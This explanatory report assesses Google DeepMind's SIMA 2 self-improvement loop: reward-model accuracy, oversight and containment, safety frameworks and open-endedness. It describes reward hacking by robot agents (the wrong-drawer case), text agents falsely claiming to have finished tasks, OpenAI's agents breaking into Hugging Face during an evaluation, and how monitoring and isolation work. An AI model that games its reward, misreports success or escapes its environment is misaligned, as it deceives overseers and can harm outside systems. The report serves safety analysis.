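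The SIMA Team compared its self-improved agent with agents that had never practised in ASKA. This tests the whole loop, but it can't show how much the task setter contributed. To measure that, the team would have needed another agent that practised for just as long on tasks chosen at random or listed by people. Zhang and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for *OMNI* and found that the way tasks were chosen made a large difference.

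### Training in cities and testing in nature

In the Genie 3 experiment, the team trained the agent in generated city scenes and tested it in generated natural scenes. Most tasks involved finding something and going to it, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop during training or a red mushroom during testing.

The retrained agent scored higher than the initial one on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher on most of the tasks in natural scenes, but on the rest it did no better and may have done worse.

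The points are on the reward model's scale from 0 to 100, so they aren't percentage points of success. A gain of 25 could turn a failure at 30 into a success at 55. It could also raise an attempt from 60 to 85, which may only mean the agent made fewer detours.

The technical report describes an existing set of Genie 3 tasks that the SIMA Team divided along with the worlds, so the tasks were probably fixed in advance, like those on the first ASKA list. The team's announcement can give the impression that Gemini also invented the Genie 3 tasks, because its general description of the loop begins with Gemini providing a task.

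The Genie 3 experiment tests whether practice in one kind of place helps in another. That is harder than the ASKA test, where the agent practised and was scored on the same fixed list of tasks. But the Genie 3 experiment covers a narrower range of skills, since walking to a mushroom requires no crafting or menus.

### When the grader also measures the gain

A reward model can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail an attempt that succeeded or pass one that failed. If *s* is the agent's true success rate, *p* is the share of successes that the grader passes and *f* is the share of failures that it passes, then:

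reported success rate = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose, as an invented example, that a grader passes 90% of true successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 25 of 100 attempts, the grader will on average pass 22.5 of the successes and 7.5 of the 75 failures. The measured success rate will average 30%, close to the true 25%.

Now suppose that training changes how the agent fails, so that the grader passes 40% of its failures. The agent still succeeds in 25 attempts out of 100, but the reported success rate is now 52.5%. The table shows that a real improvement, or a mixture of the two, could produce the same figure.

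| Situation | True success rate | Failures that the grader passes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| After training, no real gain | 25% | 40% | 52.5% |
| After training, some real gain | 40% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| After training, all of the gain real | 53.1% | 10% | 52.5% |

Checking the grader before training doesn't show which of these happened. Someone who assumed that the grader still passed 10% of failures, as it originally did, would calculate that the agent's true success rate had more than doubled to 53%.

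In this example, the grader stays the same during training, but the attempts it judges change. An untrained agent often fails by walking into a rock, which is easy to recognise as a failure, while a trained agent may fail by standing next to the wrong building, which looks much more like success. If the grader scores such failures highly, training makes them more common, much as training in the learned version of Doom favoured tricks that worked only there.

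### What happens when robots train on a model's judgement

Researchers can compare a model's reward with what actually happened in a simulated robot task. Several studies from 2026 do this and show that a rising reward can be very weak evidence of better performance.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm using only rewards from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. They ran the experiment five times, each with a different random start. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often gave rewards too early, for instance when the robot had picked up an object but not yet put it in the right place.

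The researchers reduced the problem by improving the grader's instructions. A second model looked at the grader's mistakes on a few human demonstrations, proposed new wording, and kept it if the mistakes became rarer. The researchers gave correctly rejecting a failure 100 times as much weight as correctly recognising a success. This could produce a grader that rejects every attempt, so they repeated the search from different starting points and chose the best result. Robots trained using the grader with the new instructions did better than those trained with other model-based rewards.

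The same kind of model gave a useless reward with one instruction and a useful one with another, which further supports the SIMA Team's calibration of its rubric.

A rise in true success doesn't rule out reward hacking either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. The robot's true success rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it failed by opening the upper drawer rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers used the simulator's record of success as the reward instead, the success rate rose 13.9 points and the rate of opening the upper drawer hardly changed.

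They then tried the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Rewarded by Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Rewarded by the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer could barely tell successes from failures involving the wrong drawer, even though the success rate and its overall accuracy both suggested it was working. Given a random success and a random failure from the robot's original attempts, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall accuracy was high because most of the original failures were clumsy and easy to recognise.

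Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes became more common. They analyse a form of reinforcement learning that discourages the policy from moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training changes the frequency of each attempt according to its score:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

The constant β controls how far the policy can move. For example, suppose an agent in ASKA is given the instruction "Go near the raw food silo", β is 0.5, and the agent has three ways of responding. All the numbers are invented.

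| What the agent does | Score, from 0 to 1 | Frequency before training | Frequency after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the silo | 0.8 | 20% | 41.4% |
| Goes to a different building | 0.7 | 15% | 25.4% |
| Wanders off | 0.1 | 65% | 33.2% |

The grader correctly scores the silo higher than the other building. The agent still goes to the wrong building more often after training, because that mistake scores far higher than wandering off, which it usually did before.

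The researchers used this reasoning to predict results before training. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block beside a decoy cube. The researchers predicted that training on Robometer's scores would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

They fixed this problem by putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, rendering the images again and having Robometer score those instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, and training no longer made it more common. This fix would be hard to copy in SIMA's experiments because ASKA doesn't give researchers that kind of control over its objects, and Genie 3's worlds have no stored objects to put back.

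These results don't show that SIMA 2 learned to visit the wrong buildings. Robometer judged the drawer task from only eight frames, and the SIMA Team calibrated its own reward model. The team also hasn't published its update rule, so the formula may not describe SIMA 2's training exactly. But any rule that favours high scores can have a similar effect if the grader scores the wrong attempts highly.

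### How accurate are the graders?

The most direct evidence on Gemini models as judges comes from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which asked 13 models whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 collections. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing would give 0.50.

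So the best grader was wrong about one time in four. The hypothetical grader that passed 90% of successes and 10% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, considerably better than any model in this test.

The models tended to predict success when the evidence was unclear, which is more dangerous for training than wrongly predicting failure. Asking them to reason for longer didn't help. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones. Cropping the picture to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

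SIMA 2's tasks are probably easier to judge than many of these. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models did well when success depended on which object had visibly moved, but badly when it depended on whether two things were touching. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where parts had to fit together. In ASKA, an open menu or a burning fire is easy to see, but "Go closer to the rain collector" is harder to judge because the grader has to decide how close is close enough.

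Generated worlds add another uncertainty. *FailBench* points to WorldGym, a 2025 project that checked GPT-4o's judgement on recordings of real robots and then used it to judge generated videos. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the real recordings may not hold for the generated ones. The SIMA Team calibrated its rubric on a small set of trajectories and doesn't state whether any came from Genie 3. If they all came from games, the accuracy of the Genie 3 scores is uncertain for the same reason.

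*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes failures that such a gap can hide. In that work, researchers trained a model to generate videos of robots at work, using general measures of video quality as the reward. Some videos received high scores even though they showed the task going wrong. SIMA 2's team trained the agent and not the world model, but in both cases a grader has to detect plausible-looking errors from a generated video alone.

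Wrong verdicts can also affect what the agent does next. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests in which a planner gave a robot one command at a time and moved on when a detector reported success. Making 10% of the detector's verdicts wrong did no harm. As errors became more common, false reports of success hurt much more than missed successes, probably because the planner moved on too early. SIMA 2's task setter could likewise move on from a skill too early.

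### Reasons to believe the gains

Reward hacking is unlikely to explain all of SIMA 2's improvement, mainly because the agent built a shelter. It couldn't have done that just by learning to get high scores from a reward model, and agents that hadn't practised in ASKA got much less far.

The size of the gain on the fixed list also makes it less likely that grader error explains all of it. In the worked example, a grader would have to start passing 90% of failures to report a 90% success rate with no real improvement. A success test built into Robometer's published training method did pass 89% of wrong-drawer failures, and Gumbsch and colleagues' robot collected rewards without ever succeeding. But here the grader would have to make such errors across tasks involving berries, campfires, menus and silos, using a rubric that the team had checked against human choices.

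That check is weaker evidence after training than before it, because people compared attempts from a particular set of recordings and the retrained agent's attempts may have looked quite different. If none of the recordings showed an agent confidently approaching the wrong building, the comparisons couldn't have shown how the rubric would score that mistake. Having people compare the retrained agent's attempts would have been more informative, but the team doesn't report doing so.

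The gains in natural scenes make it unlikely that SIMA 2 had only memorised a few streets, but some mistakes can also carry over from the city to the forest. An agent that learned to walk up to any brightly coloured object might find the lollipop and the red mushroom quite often without understanding either instruction. If the grader scored such attempts too generously in the city, it would probably do the same in the forest.

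The team's published examples show the retrained agent going to a rain collector and putting out a fire, which the initial agent couldn't do. Viewers can check these examples without trusting any score, but because they were selected, they don't show how often the agent succeeds.

An agent's own claim of success is much weaker evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that work through text, for example in customer service. In some settings, the agents claimed to have finished the task in 45% to 48% of the cases where they had failed. SIMA 2 also announces when it thinks it has finished, so a message such as "I found a campfire" needs a visible campfire to support it.

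A grader can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the agent in the worked example succeeded every time, its score would still be only 90%. SIMA 2's scores could therefore understate its progress on some tasks, particularly if the reward model penalized detours heavily.

SIMA 2 therefore very likely learned new skills in ASKA, but the scores are a poor guide to how much it learned. In Genie 3, every outcome depends on a judgement about the video, so the main evidence of real learning is the transfer to natural scenes.

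### The missing checks

The SIMA Team had already tested the initial SIMA 2 in ASKA without the reward model, using software that checks on-screen text and the agent's actions. The team doesn't report how the retrained agent did on the same test. A gain there would have been much more convincing than a gain in the reward model's scores.

The team also had people judge videos from six of the training games, but ASKA was not among them, and the team doesn't mention anyone re-scoring the attempts from the loop. Without those new scores, readers can't calculate how often the reward model passed failures before training, or tell whether it did so more often afterwards.

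*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses measurements of this kind, tracking the gap between the reward and the true outcome and the rate at which training produces newly rewarded failures. The experiments cover models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Rewards based on keywords could introduce new shortcuts, while those based on an answer's meaning helped reduce hacking. The design of SIMA 2's rubric may likewise affect reward hacking.

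The written results for the loop also omit the number of training runs and any margins of error. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different agents from the same starting point, so a single run may be lucky. Luo and colleagues trained five separate policies for their main comparison and gave a range for each result. For the drawer task, the plausible gain in success ranged from about 7 to 14 points. The SIMA Team's largest gains are probably too big to be due to chance, but some of the smaller ones in natural scenes might be.

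It is also unknown whether the loop weakened the agent's other skills. The team measured how learning to play games affected SIMA 2's mathematics and science, but it doesn't report similar tests after the loop or say whether practising in ASKA made the agent worse at Valheim or No Man's Sky. An agent that forgets one game while learning the next would need to keep practising all of them, so the loop would take more compute.

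### Replication and later results

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments as of early November 2026, and the agent isn't publicly available. If another group built its own version of the loop and it failed in ASKA, that might only mean the group had a weaker agent or a worse rubric.

Ghasemipour and colleagues' results with block-pushing robots are better evidence for the general method, but they can't confirm the size of the gains in ASKA or Genie 3.

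Google DeepMind hasn't published a stronger result for SIMA since then, as far as its public accounts show. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), an August 2026 review of the company's research on games, still presented SIMA 2 as the current agent and gave no new results from the loop. The release of Genie 4 in October did not change this.

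## What oversight did the loop have?

People could oversee the SIMA 2 loop by controlling what the agent practised, what counted as success, which attempts went into training, and what the agent could reach outside the game. The SIMA Team describes some of these controls, and others seem likely from the way the loop worked.

| Point of control | What the team states | What seems likely | What it doesn't disclose |
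|---|---|---|---|
| What to practise | People supplied the fixed list and wrote the task setter's prompt | Nobody approved each of the task setter's instructions in advance | Whether a filter blocked any instructions |
| What counts as success | People calibrated the rubric, and a Gemini model scored each attempt | Most scores went into the dataset without a person seeing them | Whether people checked any scores while the loop was running |
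| What enters training | The agent trained on its own scored attempts | The developers could inspect the data between rounds | Whether they did so or removed any attempts |
| What the agent can reach | It acts through a keyboard and mouse | The games ran on servers like those used for the first SIMA | Where the games ran and whether they had internet access |

The task setter could change the task in the middle of an episode, so having a person approve every instruction would have been slow. A person could still have read the instructions afterwards. A task setter prompted to focus on progress in the game might tell the agent to steal food from a villager. This would harm nobody in a single-player game, but the developers might not want to train an agent to do it. They might never find out that they had unless they filtered the instructions or had someone read them.

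The rubric may have a similar gap. The two criteria the team names, completion and directness, both concern how well the agent plays. If the rubric doesn't penalize damage, an agent that smashes through a fence to reach berries could score higher than one that walks around it.

The team filtered out poor-quality play from the human recordings before training on them, but doesn't describe a similar step for the agent's own attempts. Between rounds of training, the team could have watched some of the highest-scoring attempts, removed any that didn't deserve their scores, and tested the new agent before letting it continue.

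### How isolated was the agent?

Abi Raad and colleagues ran the first SIMA's games in what they call a secure Google Cloud environment. The system streamed each game's virtual display to the agent, which ran remotely as a separate program. Scripts installed the game, started it and loaded a saved position. The researchers concentrated on single-player games, so the agent's mistakes didn't affect other players.

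The SIMA Team doesn't say where SIMA 2's games ran. They probably ran on similar servers, since SIMA 2 is part of the same project and trained on many of the same games, but it's unclear whether the copies of ASKA had internet access.

SIMA 2's controls also limit what it can reach, and the team describes no tool for running code or searching the web. But a keyboard and mouse can operate almost any program. If a game crashed to the desktop, the agent could in principle open a web browser, unless the developers had restricted its key presses to the game. This seems less of a risk in a Genie 3 world, where a key press is only an input to the world model.

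### The precautions that Google DeepMind reported

An independent committee approved the ethics and privacy of the data collection for the first SIMA, including how much Google DeepMind paid the players. The developers also consulted internal ethics teams and assessed the project's risks in writing. They were concerned that the agent might learn violent or explicit behaviour from games, or pick up stereotypes from the way games portray people. They also considered how somebody might misuse a future version.

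Abi Raad and colleagues worked with the company's ethics and safety teams to set "red-lines" for behaviour in games, and excluded any game whose content crossed them. They list continuous safety evaluations among their precautions, but the body of their report gives no results from these evaluations. They also kept the agent in a controlled, closed environment for the time being.

Choosing suitable games is an effective control when an agent learns by copying people, because the developers can check the recordings before training begins. It is a weaker control in SIMA 2's loop, where the agent produces its own training data. Even a peaceful game can allow destructive play, and nobody can inspect the agent's attempts until it has made them.

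The SIMA Team worked with Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation Team on SIMA 2, and released the agent as a limited preview to a small group of academics and game developers, partly to learn more about the risks. The SIMA Team writes in both the announcement and the technical report that its commitment to responsible development applies particularly to the agent's ability to improve itself. Neither document names a risk of self-improvement, describes a precaution specific to it or gives any safety test results.

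The limited preview controls who can use the finished agent, but it doesn't control training, which happens before anyone outside the company gets access.

The team reports no test of whether SIMA 2 still refuses harmful requests. Such a test would have been useful because learning to play games, which lowered the model's scores in mathematics and science, could also have weakened any refusal training Gemini had received. The loop then trained the agent further to follow instructions.

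### What changes when a model replaces the human judge

The first SIMA's developers typically collected five human ratings for each video. They used these ratings to test the agent, not to train it, but the ratings still show what people lose when a model takes over the judging.

Suppose that each of five judges is wrong about 20% of the videos and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three judges make a mistake on the same video:

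10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five judges were each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. Real judges would do somewhat worse, because an ambiguous video can confuse several of them at once. But a reward model with the same 20% error rate may gain almost nothing from repeated judgements. If it mistakes a workshop hut for a shelter, it will probably make the same mistake all five times.

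SIMA 2 may also share the reward model's mistakes, because both come from the Gemini family. If both mistake the hut for a shelter, the agent will walk to the hut and the reward model will give it a high score. A person who knows the game would probably notice the mistake. A person can also object to something nobody thought to put in the rubric, such as the agent opening a different program.

People now set the scoring rules in advance instead of judging each attempt. As far as the SIMA Team reports, nobody reviewed the individual scores used to train the agent.

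Reviewing every attempt would remove much of the loop's advantage, but people could watch a random sample. If a particular fault occurs in a share *q* of the attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* videos is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 2% of attempts, a person who watches 50 videos has a 64% chance of seeing it, and a person who watches 150 has a 95% chance. If each video lasts 40 seconds, watching 150 would take 100 minutes. For a fault that occurs in one attempt in a thousand, a 95% chance would require about 3,000 videos, or 33 hours of watching. The developers would also have to repeat the check after each round of training, because the agent's mistakes change as it learns.

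Spot checks like these are a practical way to catch common faults, but they're less useful for rare, serious ones, such as an agent escaping from the game. Those faults call for isolation and automatic alarms.

### Was this enough for a game agent?

There is a good case that the oversight was sufficient. If the reward model makes mistakes in ASKA, the agent will probably end up bad at picking berries. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that researchers can restart a game if the agent crashes a spaceship. SIMA 2 also has a short memory and struggles with long tasks, so it is poorly suited to carrying out a complicated plan. Having people judge every attempt would be a large expense for an agent that only plays games.

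The case against leaving scores unreviewed is that researchers who get used to doing so in games may continue when mistakes have worse consequences. The SIMA Team presents the loop as a general method that could work in any environment, and hopes that agents like SIMA 2 will eventually control robots. In the announcement, the team also looks forward to agents that learn "with minimal human intervention". A robot that receives a high score for putting a hot pan on the wrong surface could start a fire, and the damage couldn't be reversed as it can in a game.

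The argument for light oversight is convincing for ASKA because it depends on the limits of the game and the agent. It wouldn't apply to a robot or to an agent with access to an ordinary computer, so a later project would need its own justification.

The lack of detail is harder to defend. The team singled out self-improvement as a reason for particular care, and it could have explained in a few sentences how many scores people checked and whether the games had internet access. Researchers who want to copy the loop can learn from the paper how to train the agent, but almost nothing about how to supervise the training.

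### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind also has a company-wide policy for severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.0 was in force when the company announced SIMA 2. It published version 3.1, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026, and its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* still listed that version as the newest in late July.

The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for significant but less severe harm. Two critical levels and one tracked level concern AI research and development or a model's ability to escape human control.

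| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 (critical) | People have used it to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| Automation level 1 (critical) | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Level 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | It understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out a significant loss of human control | No fixed level |

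The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A higher level protects against more capable thieves.

The SIMA Team doesn't mention the framework in its report or announcement, and SIMA doesn't appear in the framework either, so these documents don't show whether Google DeepMind assessed SIMA 2 against any version of the thresholds. The company may have assessed the original Gemini model separately, but that assessment wouldn't necessarily cover what the agent learned later.

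Google DeepMind could reasonably have decided that SIMA 2 didn't need a full assessment. The framework concerns frontier models, whose general abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. SIMA 2 started from Gemini Flash-Lite, which is generally less capable than Gemini Pro, and lost some of its reasoning ability during training. Version 3.1 also lets the company skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. SIMA 2's limited preview seems to fit that description.

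The framework treats two models as versions of the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training. SIMA 2 might therefore count as a version of Gemini Flash-Lite. A later version needs another full assessment before external release if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. SIMA 2 had clearly gained new abilities, but being able to pick berries or build a shelter doesn't obviously make a model more dangerous.

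The rules for training matter more for future loops. When a model reaches one of the research thresholds, Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to assess safeguards such as monitoring before an external release or a high-risk internal use, which includes automating AI research, but not before further development. A much more capable agent could therefore continue to train on its own attempts without that review, although the company would still have to judge that its weights were secure enough. Google DeepMind writes that it also applies safety measures during training, but the framework doesn't specify which ones a self-improvement loop must have.

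*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard. It criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. It also calls the new governance section thin. The section is one paragraph long and doesn't name the body that decides whether a risk is acceptable.

### How OpenAI tightened its controls on training

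In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This shows that a test environment may not be isolated even when its developers meant it to be.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

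OpenAI's monitoring system checks a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word). It passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning they can see. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed an important security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

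So OpenAI also relies on models for most of its monitoring. But it describes a fixed procedure for escalating suspicious events to a person who can stop the training, and the SIMA Team describes nothing similar.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed wider guidelines for reinforcement learning, which it presented as steps towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for releasing a model that has reached a critical level. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an aspiration and admits that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

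OpenAI wrote these guidelines for much more capable models than SIMA 2, some of which can attack computer systems, so it would be unfair to expect the SIMA Team to have followed them all a year earlier. Still, several of the proposals reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* would suit a game-playing agent:

- OpenAI recommends checking training data both by hand and with AI agents, and avoiding rewards for reward hacking. In SIMA 2's loop, people could watch a sample of high-scoring attempts and remove any in which the agent had only appeared to succeed.
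- It recommends storing records of what agents do so that nobody can alter them later. If the SIMA Team kept every task, video and score in this way, it could go back and check whether the reward model's mistakes became more common during training.
- It recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated grader, because training could otherwise teach the model to write reasoning that evades monitoring. The SIMA Team describes giving its reward model a video of the attempt, which suggests that the reward model doesn't see SIMA 2's written reasoning. The team doesn't say so explicitly.

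In November, OpenAI described its approach to containment in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which argues that frontier models should train without live internet access. The company runs them in restricted environments on virtual machines and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so the company can find weaknesses. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

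Most of this would be excessive for an agent learning to put out campfires. Cutting off the internet is an exception, because many single-player games can run offline. It would also reduce the harm if a game crashed and left the agent with access to the desktop and keyboard.

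## Is this recursive self-improvement, and does it lead towards superintelligence?

SIMA 2's training was not recursive self-improvement. Practice in ASKA and Genie 3 made the agent better at games, while the models that set its tasks, scored its attempts and generated its worlds stayed the same. But the SIMA Team presents the experiments as early steps in a more ambitious plan, in which agents keep learning indefinitely in AI-generated worlds. Some researchers expect this approach to lead to general AI, or even to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every person at a wide range of tasks.

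### The plan behind the experiments

Most AI researchers try to invent the parts of an intelligent machine themselves, such as its memory or its way of learning. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed leaving much of this work to an AI-generating algorithm, a program that learns how to produce general AI. The program would learn how to structure neural networks and how to train them, and it would generate the environments in which they learn. Clune considered generating the environments the hardest and least understood of the three tasks.

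Clune gives two main reasons to think this could work. First, computer vision researchers spent decades writing rules for detecting edges and textures, but systems that learned everything from data then overtook those rules. Second, evolution is a simple process, and it produced the human mind without anyone designing it. This shows that such a process can work, but evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and Clune leaves open whether a computer could do it with less.

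Clune also argues against aiming straight for intelligence. Selecting bacteria by IQ score would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero. Inventions also often come from unrelated work, as when radar research led to the microwave oven. He therefore prefers a program that keeps generating new challenges and solving them, in the hope that general intelligence will eventually emerge as one of the solutions.

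Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a small version of this idea in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. A simulated two-legged walker crosses a 2D obstacle course. Once it does well enough, the program copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap. The program keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, but the program regularly tests whether a walker from another course does better there, and copies it over if so.

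POET invented and solved courses that walkers couldn't learn by training on them from the start. A series of lessons leading directly to the same courses didn't work either, and transferring walkers between courses was essential. But POET could only vary things like gaps, stumps and rough ground, so it could never generate a door or a game of chess. Clune calls a system that could generate any possible learning environment "Darwin Complete".

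*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) moved closer to this by having a language model write the code for each environment and its reward. Simulated robots had already learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system wrote a bridge with both. When a robot failed to get through difficult terrain, the system wrote an easier course with fewer obstacles. In one run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six.

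To measure whether the system kept producing something new, the researchers also counted the environments that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robots eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The count kept rising for as long as the researchers had the resources to continue. This is encouraging, but the runs were short and the count relied on a model's ratings of what was interesting. Each robot was also trained for only one task, so the experiment doesn't show that any single agent became more general.

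*OMNI-EPIC* also gives reason for caution about SIMA 2. Faldor and colleagues considered using vision-language models to judge success, but found them too inaccurate in early tests and used code instead. Even the code agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time. SIMA 2's reward model came later and was probably better, but it had to make the same kind of judgment that those earlier models got wrong too often.

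Genie 3 falls short of the universal world model that Clune suggested as a way to make a Darwin Complete system, although the SIMA Team writes that Genie achieved this goal. Clune had in mind worlds that could include sound, touch, opponents and mathematics, whereas Genie 3 generates silent worlds with a narrow range of actions.

Unlike POET and OMNI-EPIC, Genie 3 also doesn't choose worlds according to what an agent needs to learn. In the SIMA 2 experiment, the researchers chose them. Choosing worlds automatically would require some measure of how useful a world is for learning, and Clune hadn't settled on one. He suggested rewarding the generator for worlds where agents still have something to learn and where experience from other worlds helps them learn it faster.

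Such worlds might not look realistic. Clune describes an experiment in which one network learned to produce images for training another to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real digits. Genie 3 learned to predict video, so its worlds look realistic, but they may not be the most useful for training an agent.

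### What makes a process open-ended?

The SIMA Team describes its results as "open-ended self-improvement". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define this term precisely in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They all worked at Google DeepMind, and most also worked on the first version of Genie.

By their definition, a process is open-ended for a particular observer if the things it produces, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of an agent, are both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen the first *t* of them and tries to predict a later one, number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error in that prediction, and let E stand for the average over chance.

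The process is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T′* > *T* such that:

E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

So something harder to predict is always still to come. The process is learnable if, for every *T* and every *t* < *t′* < *T*:

E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

So seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. In the table's invented example, someone watches an agent being trained and predicts what later versions will be able to do.

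| What the agent does | Versions seen so far | Error for version 5 | Error for version 10 | Error for version 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps gaining new skills | 2 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Keeps gaining new skills | 4 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Practises a fixed list | 2 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Practises a fixed list | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Both agents are learnable, because someone who has seen four versions predicts later ones more accurately than someone who has seen fewer. But only the first agent remains novel, because once the second can do everything on its list, its version 20 is no harder to predict than its version 10.

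Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why a process needs both novelty and learnability. Random static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the viewer has learned that it's random. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, each one may be new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next.

No experiment can run forever, so the researchers also call a process finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an earlier DeepMind agent that trained in a simulation with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month, so they consider it open-ended for about that long. They also count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that could beat people who had studied its earlier ones.

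Nobody has tested SIMA 2 in this way. The ASKA task list was fixed in advance, and no score could exceed 100. The shelter was further along ASKA's technology tree than the initial agent could get, but the game's designers had already set the tree's contents. In Genie 3, the team compared the agent before and after training on mostly similar navigation tasks, and two measurements can't show whether new skills would keep appearing.

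These results are compatible with open-endedness but don't demonstrate it. They show that the agent learned, as an open-ended agent would have to, but scores can also rise in a process that soon stops producing anything new.

The task setter might have kept the process going for longer. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data will eventually stop producing anything new to someone who has learned that data. But they accept that, in principle, a model could combine old ideas in new ways indefinitely if it received new information in its input. SIMA 2's task setter did receive new information, because it was given the agent's results. The SIMA Team doesn't report how many different tasks the task setter proposed or whether they became repetitive.

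The team calls the Genie 3 result "preliminary", which is fair. But elsewhere it writes that the agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly", a prediction that none of the experiments tested. The team also credits the agent here with inventing tasks, when the task setter did that.

### Which parts of the loop improved?

To test for recursion, we can look at each part of the training process and ask whether SIMA 2's progress made it better.

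| Part | What happened to it | What recursion would require |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The developers retrained it on its own attempts | Its new abilities help improve the parts below |
| Task setter | It received new results, but the model stayed the same | It gets better at choosing tasks that teach something |
| Reward model | People calibrated its prompt, but the model stayed the same | It judges harder tasks more accurately |
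| Genie 3 | It generated worlds, but the model stayed the same | Its worlds become more accurate or more useful for training |
| Training method | The researchers designed it | AI finds a better one |

The loop does contain some feedback. Each version of the agent may collect experience that the previous one couldn't. For example, an agent that can gather wood can start to practise building. But SIMA 2 didn't improve the models that were training it.

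One way to close the loop would be to use the agent's experience to improve the world model. The SIMA Team sees a possible "virtuous cycle" between more advanced world models and more capable agents. Recordings of SIMA 2's attempts pair each frame with the agent's actions, which most internet video lacks. If an agent explored ASKA and opened hundreds of doors from different angles, Genie could learn from the recordings how doors in ASKA behave. Training in a more accurate Genie might then produce a better agent.

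SIMA 2's attempts inside Genie 3 would be less useful for retraining Genie. If Genie 3 wrongly closes a door while the agent is away, the recording shows the door closed, and training on it would only reinforce the mistake. The cycle therefore needs new information from outside the generated world, such as recordings from a real game or a robot. The team doesn't report retraining Genie on any of SIMA 2's experience.

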